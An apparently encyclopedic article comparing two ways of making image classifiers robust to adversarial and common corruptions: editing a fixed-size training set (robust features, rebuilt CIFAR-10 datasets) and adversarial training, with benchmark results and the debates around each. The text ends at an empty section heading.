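# Improving a training set of fixed size to make neural networks more robust

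## Robustness, training data and what a fixed sample budget means

A neural network is robust if it still gives correct answers when its inputs are altered, whether by accident, as with a blurred photograph, or deliberately by an attacker. Image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, often reach high accuracy on ordinary test pictures but fail on versions that a person can barely tell from the originals. Engineers can try to fix this by changing the network's architecture, its training procedure or its training data. Improving the data usually means collecting more examples, but it can also mean keeping the number of examples fixed and changing what they contain. A designer may then alter pictures, correct labels and swap some examples for others, but may not store more than a set number of examples, called the sample budget. The network is then trained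 on these examples with an ordinary procedure.

### Standard training

A classifier is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. Given a dataset D of n pictures x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ, training looks for the parameters that make the average loss small:

θ* = arg min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

The loss L is a number that grows as the network puts less probability on the correct label. An optimiser takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss (the direction in which it rises fastest), moves θ a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats this over many passes through the data. This method is called empirical risk minimisation. Standard training applies it to the examples as given, without generating attacks during training.

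The training loss depends only on the stored examples, not on pictures close to them. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted that standard training therefore does not require a network to resist attack, and concluded that the training procedure would have to encode this requirement somehow. Researchers who work on the data accept this explanation, but because the loss depends on the stored examples, they try to encode the requirement in those examples instead.

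### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a network misclassify a picture it had classified correctly by computing a change too small to notice. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Accuracy under random noise is a poor measure of this weakness. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got about half of them right.

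A precise definition of an adversarial example must limit how much the picture changes. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines adversarial examples relative to a picture x that the network correctly places in class c. A second picture z is an adversarial example if it is a valid image, the network places it in a class other than c, and its distance from x is at most ε, the perturbation radius.

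Most work in the field uses one of two measures of distance. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of all the changes together. A radius means little unless the measure is known. A common ℓ∞ radius is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an 8-bit image. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values, so an attacker who changes each value by eight steps moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74.

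That arithmetic may also help explain why such small changes do so much damage. Goodfellow and colleagues considered a unit that computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. If an attacker shifts every input by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the total grows by ε·m·n. A larger picture has more inputs, so the same tiny shift to each one changes the total more. Random noise mostly cancels out in the same sum.

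To find a good perturbation, an attacker can run the training idea in reverse, holding θ still and changing the picture so that the loss goes up. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of work on robustness. For the ℓ∞ distance, one step is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

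Here xᵗ is the picture after t steps and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The attacker uses only the sign of each gradient entry, moving the corresponding pixel value up or down by the step size α. The projection Π then limits each value to within ε of the original. Suppose a pixel starts at brightness 100, ε is 8 levels, α is 2, and the gradient stays positive. The pixel goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. A fifth step would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. Attackers typically run tens or hundreds of steps, often from several random starting points inside the permitted range.

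A network's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a particular attack or corruption, so the figure is meaningful only if that attack or corruption is specified.

### What the attacker knows

A threat model specifies both the radius and what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the network's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute the gradients that PGD requires. This is the strongest assumption about the attacker's knowledge, and a defence that withstands it does not depend on keeping the network secret.

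An attacker without that access can still mount a transfer attack by training a substitute network on the same task, computing adversarial examples against it, and sending them to the target. This works because networks tend to share weaknesses. Szegedy and colleagues found that some adversarial examples made for one network also fooled others, including networks trained on entirely separate examples. Among six networks that classified digits, examples made for one caused errors in another at rates between 2% and 87%. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports higher misclassification rates, 96% against a commercial Amazon system and 89% against a Google one, after only 800 queries to each target.

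All these attacks alter the inputs to a trained network. Tampering with the training data, known as poisoning, is a separate problem. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how data affect robustness, excludes poisoning because attacks on trained networks are more common and researchers discuss them more often. In the work that follows, the defender modifies the training set.

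### Common corruptions

Most image corruption is not caused by an attacker. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a standard test with 15 types of corruption in four groups: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each type has five levels of severity. The test measures a network's average accuracy on corruptions chosen without regard to that network, whereas adversarial robustness measures the worst case, in which the change is tailored to the network. A network can do well on one and badly on the other, so a single "robustness score" that combines them must be broken down to be interpreted.

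Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the benchmark's own corruptions because they want to test how a network handles corruptions it has not seen before. Earlier work had also found that training on one type of blur did not carry over to other types. The rule matters for rewritten datasets because adding snow and blur to the training images makes a test on snow and blur easier, and the test then no longer measures how the network handles unfamiliar corruptions.

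### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

PGD follows the gradient, so it can fail to find adversarial examples when the gradient carries no useful information, even if those examples are as close to the original picture as ever. This problem is called gradient masking, and Croce and Hein describe one simple way it can arise. When a network gives the correct class a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient of the usual loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying the network's raw output scores by a large constant is enough to cause this. The multiplication makes the network more confident without changing any of its decisions, but the network then appears robust when tested with PGD.

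Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, distinguish gradient masking that a defence's design makes inevitable, which they call obfuscated gradients, from masking that a network learns in training. Many writers use "gradient masking" and "obfuscated gradients" interchangeably. Rewriting a dataset leaves the architecture unchanged, so the learned kind is the concern here. Their warning signs include transfer or other black-box attacks that beat white-box ones, one-step attacks that beat many-step ones, and random search that finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Each is odd because an attacker with more information or more steps ought to do at least as well. However, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object to treating the list as a sufficient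 test, since some cases of masking do not show these signs.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack because researchers were testing their own defences with badly tuned attacks. It combines four attacks and requires no tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that set their step size automatically, and one of these uses a loss that does not flatten when the network's outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, uses gradients of the differences between the network's output scores. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries changes to the input and keeps those that work, judging only by the outputs, so it provides a direct check for gradient masking. Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimal test, and passing it does not prove that a defence is secure. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), who maintain the public leaderboard *RobustBench*, use AutoAttack but also invite attacks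 tailored to particular defences, so that new defences do not simply adapt to the standard four.

### From a fixed dataset to a fixed model

Most machine-learning research has been model-centric, where researchers take the same dataset and compete to build a better model or training method. Adversarial training, which recomputes attacks against the current network at every step and trains on them, is model-centric. Data-centric work keeps the model fixed and changes the data. The survey *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* (2023) applies the term to improvements in either the quality or the quantity of data, so simply collecting more pictures also counts.

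The idea owes much of its popularity to Andrew Ng, the Stanford computer scientist behind the companies Landing AI and DeepLearning.AI, and to the Data-Centric AI Competition that the two companies ran in the summer of 2021. In *Ready, Set, Improve the Data!*, a letter in the newsletter The Batch, Ng argued that for many applications an open-source model was already good enough, provided someone could prepare the right data for it. Entrants received handwritten Roman numerals, some of them mislabelled or unreadable. According to Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *Augment & Valuate*, an entrant's account, there were roughly 3,000 images, and the organisers trained the same modified ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on every submission. Contestants sent in 2,458 datasets. The original data gave an accuracy of 64.4%, and the best entries reached about 86%, as Ng reported in *Congrats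 to the Data-Centric Competition Winners!*

Those 22 points are good evidence that data can matter as much as architecture. They are weaker evidence for the fixed-size approach, because the rules let a dataset grow to 10,000 images, more than three times its original size. Two entries suggest how the gain divides between editing and expansion. *How We Won the First Data-Centric AI Competition*, by the winning team Innotescus, reports that the team first deleted unreadable images, corrected wrong labels and set consistent rules for ambiguous numerals. This left 2,228 images, 22% fewer than before, and raised accuracy to 73.1%. The rest of the team's improvement came after it began rebalancing the set and filling it up to the limit with altered copies. Lee and colleagues gained only three points by removing harmful images and another 13 when they added copies altered under a learned scheme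 of transformations, though they caution that they did not test the components systematically. In these two entries, careful editing that shrank the dataset added roughly three to nine points, and expansion accounted for much of the rest. The competition also measured ordinary accuracy on unseen numerals, not accuracy under attack.

### The formal problem

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting the Potential of Datasets*, took up Ng's format, made robustness the goal, and added the stricter condition that the dataset may not grow. Write f for the fixed architecture, ERM(D) for the parameters that standard training finds on dataset D, and R for a chosen measure of robustness. The task is to find a transformation A that will

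maximise R( f, ERM(A(D)) ) subject to |A(D)| ≤ |D|

where the vertical bars count examples. The formula works from the inside out: A turns the original dataset into a new one, standard training fits the network to it, and R scores the result. The designer never touches θ directly. Judging a candidate dataset exactly takes a full training run, which makes blind trial and error expensive.

A may change any of the following:

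- the pixels of any picture, by adding noise, snow or an adversarial perturbation, or by replacing the picture altogether;
- the labels, both to correct mistakes and, where the rules accept a vector of class weights, to spread a label over several classes;
- which examples stay in the set, including how many go to each class;
- the mix of conditions, meaning the shares of clean, attacked and corrupted pictures.

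The architecture, the loss and the number of examples are fixed, and nobody may generate attacks during training. In practice, the other training settings are sometimes less restricted. For example, a robustness contest at the AAAI 2022 conference let entrants choose the optimiser, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. It also invited methods that draw on other datasets, whereas A in the formula starts from D alone.

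A fixed sample budget limits only the number of stored examples, so a designer may train several other networks, attack them for hundreds of steps per image, and save the results as ordinary training images. The designer computes these perturbations before the network that will learn from them exists, so every adversarial image in the set is a transfer attack on that network. The images stay fixed throughout training, while the network's weaknesses change from one pass over the data to the next.

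## The case for changing the data

Because fixed images cannot adapt to the network that learns from them, the case for storing robustness in a dataset depends on the claim that adversarial vulnerability comes partly from the data. Proponents argue that standard training teaches a network any pattern that predicts the label, and that ordinary data contain many predictive patterns that a tiny perturbation can reverse. If so, an engineer can remove those patterns before training starts. Proponents also note that a dataset works with any architecture or software framework and has to be built only once, however many networks train on it. And if the number of examples stays the same, any gain in robustness must come from what the examples contain.

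### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues state the claim about data precisely in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They consider a problem with two classes, labelled y = −1 and y = +1. A feature is any function f that turns an input x into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. They scale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data.

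A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it correlates with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if the correlation survives an attack:

E[ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

Here Δ(x) is the set of perturbations that the attacker may apply to x, and "inf" means taking the one that does the most damage. A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second condition for every γ ≥ 0. It helps classify ordinary inputs, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

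A classifier in this framework multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the class from the sign of the total. Standard training gives weight to features that correlate with the label, whether or not they are robust.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain useful, non-robust features in this sense. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures in ten classes. They perturbed each training picture, by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 distance, so that a standard network would place it in the next class on the list, and then labelled it as that class. A picture of a cat, for example, was labelled "deer". A new network trained on these pictures still classified 43.7% of the ordinary test set correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the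 figure was 64.4%. What a person could see in each training picture did not match its label, so the network must have learned to recognize the right classes from the perturbations.

Shared features would also explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. If two networks learn the same non-robust features from similar data, a perturbation that reverses those features will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the mislabelled set, with its perturbations computed against a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from that set, the more often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled a normally trained network of that architecture.

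### A linear example

*Towards Robust Dataset Learning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) analyses an artificial problem in which the non-robust features are in known columns of the data. The problem comes from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), which used it to show that making a model more robust can lower its clean accuracy. Each example has a label y, equally likely to be −1 or +1, and d + 1 numbers. The first number, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d numbers follows a normal distribution with mean μy and variance 1. Suppose p = 0.97, d = 10,000 and μ = 0.04.

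Each of these weak features is almost useless alone, since its sign matches the label only 51.6% of the time. The average of all 10,000 still has a mean of 0.04y, but its standard deviation is 1/√10,000, or 0.01, instead of 1. Its mean is therefore four standard deviations from zero on the correct side, and the average has the wrong sign only about 3 times in 100,000, compared with 3 times in 100 for the strong feature x₁.

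An attacker who can shift every number by up to 0.08 can move all the weak features against the label. This changes the mean of their average from 0.04y to −0.04y, so the average is now right only about 3 times in 100,000. The same attack moves x₁ from 1 to 0.92, which doesn't change its sign. By the definitions above, the attack lowers the usefulness of the weak features' average, rescaled to variance 1, from 0.97 to −0.97, and that of the strong feature from 0.94 to 0.86. Standard training has good reason to prefer the average, which is more useful than the strong feature before the attack, even though the attack reverses it.

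Wu and colleagues model standard training as a linear support vector machine, which looks for the weights w that minimise

E[ max(0, 1 − y w·x) ] + λ‖w‖²

The first term penalises predictions that are wrong or only narrowly right, and the second penalises large weights. The first lemma, adapted from the 2018 paper, assumes that μ ≥ 4/√d and p ≤ 0.975, which both hold here. Under these assumptions, the trained classifier has a clean accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 0.2% against ℓ∞ attacks of radius 2μ or more.

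The proof shows that the weak features all receive the same weight and that x₁ receives less than √d = 100 times that weight. In units of one weak feature's weight, the weak features together contribute about 400 towards the correct label, with a standard deviation of 100, and x₁ contributes less than 100 in either direction. An attack of 0.08 changes the 400 to −400, and x₁'s contribution is too small to offset that. The lemma concerns the best classifier for the whole distribution, so collecting more examples of the same kind would not help.

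Editing the examples does help. Suppose an engineer replaces every weak feature in the training data with the constant 1 and leaves x₁, the label and the number of examples unchanged. A constant carries no information about the label, so the penalty on large weights pushes the weights on these features to zero, and the trained classifier follows the sign of x₁. It is right 97% of the time on the unedited test data, and remains so under any attack smaller than 1, because such an attack cannot change the sign of x₁. The edit lowers clean accuracy by just under three points and raises robust accuracy from below 0.2% to 97%.

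Wu and colleagues also prove that an optimiser looking for the best training data would remove the weak features in this way. Let D′ be any candidate training distribution and w(D′) the weights that standard training finds on it. They choose D′ to minimise

E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of max(0, 1 − y w(D′)·(x + δ)) ] + λ‖w(D′)‖²

where the expectation runs over the original data. Their first theorem says that if μ ≤ ε < 1, every optimal D′ leads to a classifier with zero weight on all the weak features and positive weight on x₁. A unit of weight on a weak feature gains μ on average and exposes the classifier to a loss of ε, so it is not worth having. A unit of weight on x₁ gains 2p − 1, or 0.94 here. Strictly, then, x₁ keeps a positive weight only if ε is below 0.94, a condition the theorem leaves out. The second theorem says that the resulting classifier has clean and robust accuracy of at least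 p on the original distribution for any attack smaller than 1, and it gives the constant-filled data as one solution. An extension allows the weak features to follow any symmetric distributions with means of at most 1, as long as ε is below 1 and no smaller than the largest mean.

These results assume a linear classifier, unlimited data and an exact solution to the optimisation problem. They show that editing the data can be enough to make a classifier robust, but not that a practical algorithm will find the right edit for a deep network.

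Ilyas and colleagues study another simple model, in which vulnerability has an explicit formula. Two classes form Gaussian clouds with opposite centres and the same covariance matrix Σ, and the attacker pays a price, set by a constant C, for moving a point. For a classifier fitted by maximum likelihood, the attack adds a loss of

tr[ (I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)² ] − d

where I is the identity matrix, d is the number of dimensions and tr adds up the diagonal entries. Apart from the attacker's price, the formula depends only on the data. For a given total variance, the added loss is smallest when the data spread equally in every direction. In two dimensions with C = 1, variances of 2 and 2 give an added loss of 6, while variances of 1.5 and 2.5 give about 9.8. The classifier is most sensitive in the directions where the data vary least, so a short step there does a lot of damage.

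### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 from a robust network

Photographs have no column of non-robust features to overwrite. Ilyas and colleagues dealt with this by letting a robust network decide which features to keep. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 adversarially, using seven-step PGD attacks with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.
2. Take the activations in the network's second-to-last layer as its internal representation of a picture, g(x). The last layer only computes weighted sums of these activations, so they are the features that the robust network uses.
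3. For each training picture x with label y, draw another training picture at random, ignoring its label.
4. Change the drawn picture by gradient descent for 1,000 steps so as to minimise ‖g(xᵣ) − g(x)‖₂, where xᵣ is the picture being changed. Keep every pixel within its valid range, but put no other limit on how far the picture may move.
5. Store the result under the label y.

The random starting picture is meant to make the non-robust features useless for predicting the label. Suppose x shows a ship and the starting picture shows a frog. Gradient descent gives the frog picture the features that the robust network detects in the ship. Patterns that the robust network does not use should stay roughly as they were in the frog picture. The pictures stored as ships started out as pictures from all ten classes, so the leftover patterns do not predict "ship". This reasoning assumes that gradient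 descent leaves these patterns roughly unchanged, which Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge they cannot guarantee.

The procedure makes one new picture from each old one, so the dataset stays the same size. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on the new dataset in the standard way and tested it on the original test pictures. As a control, they built a second dataset the same way, but with the representation from a standard, non-robust network. The radii below are ℓ2 distances.

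| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original data | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original data | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, control dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

At the smaller radius, the robust dataset raised robust accuracy from under 5% to 48% with no attacks during training, a little under three-fifths of what adversarial training achieved. At the larger radius, it reached less than a third of adversarial training's robust accuracy. Clean accuracy was lower than with either standard or adversarial training on the original data. Building the dataset from random noise instead of a random picture, and running 10,000 steps, gave a similar 48.27% robust accuracy at the smaller radius and a better 29.40% at the larger one.

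The control dataset shows that the rebuilding process alone does not make a dataset robust. Its pictures mostly resemble the random starting pictures, so many of them look mislabelled to a person. A network trained on them still classifies ordinary test pictures with 87.68% accuracy, but it has almost no robustness.

Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks' robust accuracy with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and with a second loss function, and it never dropped by more than two points. However, these are all gradient attacks, and *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* (Tsilivis, Su and Kempe, 2022) later found that networks trained on such datasets fail against AutoAttack.

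### Portability, cost and a fixed count

A robust dataset is easier to share than a robust network. Wu and colleagues point out that the recipient of a network needs a compatible software framework, the same architecture and the saved weights. With a dataset, the recipient can train whatever network suits the task, in any framework. Tsilivis and colleagues likewise call datasets "more modular than models". Ilyas and colleagues provide some evidence for this, as they obtained the same results when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to build the dataset.

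Moving to a different task may be harder. *Evaluating the Robustness of Off-Road Autonomous Driving Segmentation against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) applied the 2019 recipe to segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a scene. The researchers trained two kinds of network, UNet and LinkNet, on the rebuilt pictures and used no attacks in training or testing. Some scores resembled those from standard training, but the paper describes its numerical results as misleading. The networks did not produce proper segmentations even on clean pictures, so the dataset is of little use despite being easy to share.

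Changing the data can save computing time, because a robust dataset can be reused, while adversarial training has to start afresh for every new network. Wu and colleagues report that their method produces a robust version of CIFAR-10 in about two hours on one NVIDIA RTX A5000 graphics card. Adapting a network to it then takes at most ten minutes, against more than a day for adversarial training on the same card. At those rates, ten networks would take less than four hours instead of more than ten days. The comparison somewhat favors the robust dataset, because the ten minutes cover only the fine-tuning of a network that has already had standard training. It also leaves out robustness. Wu and colleagues say they want a fast method for people with little computing power and are not trying to set a record for robustness.

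The 2019 recipe takes much more computation at the start, because it needs a full run of adversarial training and then 1,000 gradient steps for each of 50,000 pictures. Seven-step adversarial training computes about eight gradients per picture in each pass through the data, so rebuilding the dataset takes roughly as much computation as another 125 passes. That makes little sense for someone who needs a single robust network, but it could be worthwhile for an organisation that publishes the dataset once for many users. Wu and colleagues suggest that people with limited hardware could hand the job to a cloud service.

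If a dataset improves and grows at the same time, as in Ng's competition, it is hard to tell which change was responsible for the result. Keeping the number of examples fixed removes this ambiguity. For example, the robust dataset and its control have the same number of pictures and were made by the same procedure, but training on the robust dataset gives 48.20% robust accuracy at the smaller radius, while training on the control gives 0.82%, so quantity cannot explain the difference. Ilyas and colleagues add that the robust dataset contains less information about the original pictures than the original training set does, so in this case robustness came from removing information.

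### Does the dataset only copy a robust network?

The 2019 recipe starts with an adversarially trained network, so a critic can argue that the robustness came from the training procedure and that the images only transferred it to the new network. The control experiment is consistent with this reading, since a robust source network produced a robust dataset and a non-robust one did not. Ilyas and colleagues themselves say that the experiment can be seen as a form of distillation, in which a new model learns to mimic an existing one.

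Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) defend their interpretation in *Discussion and Author Responses*, a set of replies to other researchers. They argue that the dataset cannot simply encode the first network's weights, because the results also hold for networks with different architectures, whose weights have no counterpart in the original. They conclude that the data must transmit features, as they had hypothesised. They also use the robust dataset as a counterexample to explanations that blame adversarial vulnerability on a standard ingredient of deep learning, such as the optimiser, the ResNet architecture or the large number of parameters. Networks with all these ingredients became more robust when only the data changed, so none of the ingredients can make a network vulnerable on every dataset.

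These replies are convincing evidence that a training set can carry robustness, wherever the robustness first came from. The objection still applies to the stronger claim that better data can replace adversarial training, because the 2019 recipe only moves adversarial training to an earlier stage and loses much of the robustness in the process. The linear example does not require a robust network to start from, and both Wu and colleagues and Tsilivis and colleagues later designed methods that optimise the training images directly, without one. These methods still compute attacks while building the dataset.

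### Disputes over the robust-features account

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples do not come from real features of the data, although the title *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* suggests that they all do. Nakkiran's examples fool one network but do not transfer to others, and a new network cannot learn anything useful about ordinary pictures from them. They reflect quirks of a particular classifier. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to blame the data alone. They claim that fixing such quirks will not be enough to make networks robust while useful, non-robust features remain.

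Nakkiran also built a dataset on which standard networks became vulnerable only if the labels contained errors or the networks overfitted by learning chance details of the training examples. This is a different cause of vulnerability from non-robust features, but it also gives the data-centric approach some support, since an editor can correct label errors.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, found a gap in the definitions. Adding a useful, robust feature to a useless, fragile one can produce a combination that formally counts as useful and non-robust, although all its predictive value comes from the robust part. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that the definitions allow this but argued that their experiment with mislabelled pictures rules it out in practice. If the predictive part were robust, the small perturbations could not have reversed it, so the network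 would have learned to connect it with the wrong label and failed on the test set.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raised a broader challenge in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They argued that a truly useful feature should help under many kinds of learning, and that the 2019 experiments had tested only supervised classification. They added three methods that learn from pictures without using labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to represent two altered versions of the same picture similarly, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise. For each method, they trained a simple classifier on the resulting representation, then divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with the original pictures.

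On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, non-robust features scored 0.645 under supervised learning but only 0.141 under diffusion and 0.074 under contrastive learning. Robust features scored 0.880, 0.861 and 0.775. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. Attacks also transferred well between architectures trained with the same method, but poorly between methods, even when the architecture was the same.

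If non-robust features are only shortcuts, removing them from a dataset should lose little of lasting value. But Li and colleagues also trained networks on robust versions of CIFAR-10 with all four methods, and the results weaken the case for changing the data. Contrastive learning on a dataset built from a supervised robust network produced a robust accuracy of just 0.23% under AutoAttack, at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. So even if a robust dataset works with any network, it won't necessarily work with any learning method. Li and colleagues conclude that vulnerability comes from both data and models, and that lasting robustness will require work on both.

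## The case for changing the training procedure

Supporters of adversarial training hold that robustness has to come from the training procedure. The attacks a network must withstand depend on its current weights, which change at every step, so attacks stored in a dataset in advance go out of date. Adversarial training leaves the stored images unchanged and generates new attacks against the network throughout training. It has produced the best published robustness results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which makes it the natural standard for judging a robust dataset.

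### The min-max objective

Adversarial training looks for the parameters

θ* = arg min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where the expectation runs over pictures x and their labels y. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: with the weights fixed, find the permitted perturbation δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the designer's problem: find weights for which even that worst loss is small on average. Without the inner maximum, the formula describes standard training. With it, the network has to do well on every picture within ε of each training picture, and the worst δ depends on θ.

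Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so researchers approximate it with PGD. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use a typical recipe for CIFAR-10, in which one training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training pictures with their labels.
2. Give each picture a random starting perturbation within the radius of 8/255.
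3. Run ten PGD steps of 2/255 each against the current weights, which stay fixed while the loss goes up.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked pictures and move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it.
5. Discard the attacked pictures and draw the next batch, which the attack will perturb against the updated weights.

The loss in step 4, known as TRADES, also covers the clean pictures, so the designer can trade some robustness for clean accuracy or the reverse. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, the ten attack steps make each training step take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

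Step 4 treats δ as a constant, although δ depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that if δ is the worst perturbation, the gradient of the loss at that δ is also the gradient of the inner maximum. PGD finds only an approximate worst case, so for real networks the theorem supports the method but doesn't prove that it works.

Training on a weak attack in step 3 gives little protection against stronger ones. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained a network on ImageNet with fresh attacks at every step, but each attack used a single gradient. Under a one-step attack of eight brightness levels, accuracy was 74.5%, compared with 27.2% after standard training. Under an iterative version of the same attack, a network trained this way scored only 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for an undefended one.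 They also trained on iterative attacks but saw no benefit, and suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

### Why a stored perturbation goes stale

The linear example from the case for changing the data shows what can go wrong when an engineer computes the attacks once and stores them. It has one strong feature, x₁, and 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.04y and a variance of 1. Wu and colleagues prove that the worst ℓ∞ attack on a linear classifier with weights w is

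δ = −ε · sign(y w)

The attack moves each feature by ε in whichever direction hurts, and that direction depends on the sign of the feature's weight.

Suppose an engineer attacks the ordinary classifier once, with ε = 0.08, and stores the perturbed examples with their correct labels. The weak features all have positive weights, so the attack moves their means from 0.04y to −0.04y. They now predict the label as well as before, but with the opposite sign, so standard training on the stored examples gives these features negative weights. The new classifier is right more than 99% of the time on examples perturbed in the same way, but less than 0.2% of the time on unmodified ones.

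Recomputing the attack prevents this, because the attack on a feature changes direction when its weight turns negative. Under attack, a weak feature with weight w contributes on average 0.04w − 0.08|w| towards the correct label. This is −0.04 for w = 1 and −0.12 for w = −1, so any nonzero weight does harm. Adversarial training therefore pushes these weights to zero and leaves a classifier that relies on x₁.

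A stored attack can also succeed in this example if its size is right. With ε = 0.04, it moves the weak features' means to exactly zero, so they carry no information about the label and standard training ignores them. But photographs contain many features of different strengths. A single stored attack will probably cancel some, leave others useful and reverse the rest, and the network can then rely on the features that weren't cancelled.

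### Current results

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 adversarially trained networks on the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the top network has a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack and a clean accuracy of 93.6%. On ImageNet, at 4/255, the top network has a robust accuracy of 62.12% and a clean accuracy of 78.80%. The newest leaderboard entry dates from 2024.

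Both records come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which adds a final step to networks that have already been adversarially trained. It freezes the weights, measures the mean and spread of each internal channel over the training set, and replaces values close to the mean with the mean. Small variations around the mean should tell the network little about the class but give an attacker something to exploit. This step raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet, with adversarial training accounting for the rest of the robustness. Because the gradient is zero wherever a value is replaced, part of the gain could be gradient masking, although AutoAttack includes one attack that needs no gradients.

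A more recent network comes close without this treatment. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) used ten-step adversarial training on a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. On CIFAR-10, it reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images. Researchers who need a robust ImageNet classifier also still use adversarial training. For example, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares machine and human vision using four such networks, all trained with three-step PGD at a radius of 4/255.

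The leading CIFAR-10 networks also trained on millions of synthetic images, so these figures are not a fair target for a dataset of 50,000 pictures. Wu, Song and colleagues adversarially trained a smaller transformer on the original 50,000 pictures alone, and it had 56.85% robust accuracy and 77.16% clean accuracy. The robust accuracy comes from 40-step PGD, which Bartoldson and colleagues say tends to give results about one point higher than AutoAttack.

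Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel matched each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture and found an average loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The most robust ImageNet network is 12.2 points less accurate on clean pictures than the best ordinary one. A robust dataset that kept more of the clean accuracy could therefore be useful even if it gave less robust accuracy than adversarial training.

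Larger networks and more training will not necessarily close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many adversarial training runs and predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. They estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on pictures attacked with AutoAttack, because roughly a tenth of the pictures no longer looked like their original class. If the human study's estimate is right, part of the remaining error comes from the test, and no change to the training procedure or the data can remove it.

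### Stored attacks on ordinary and robust networks

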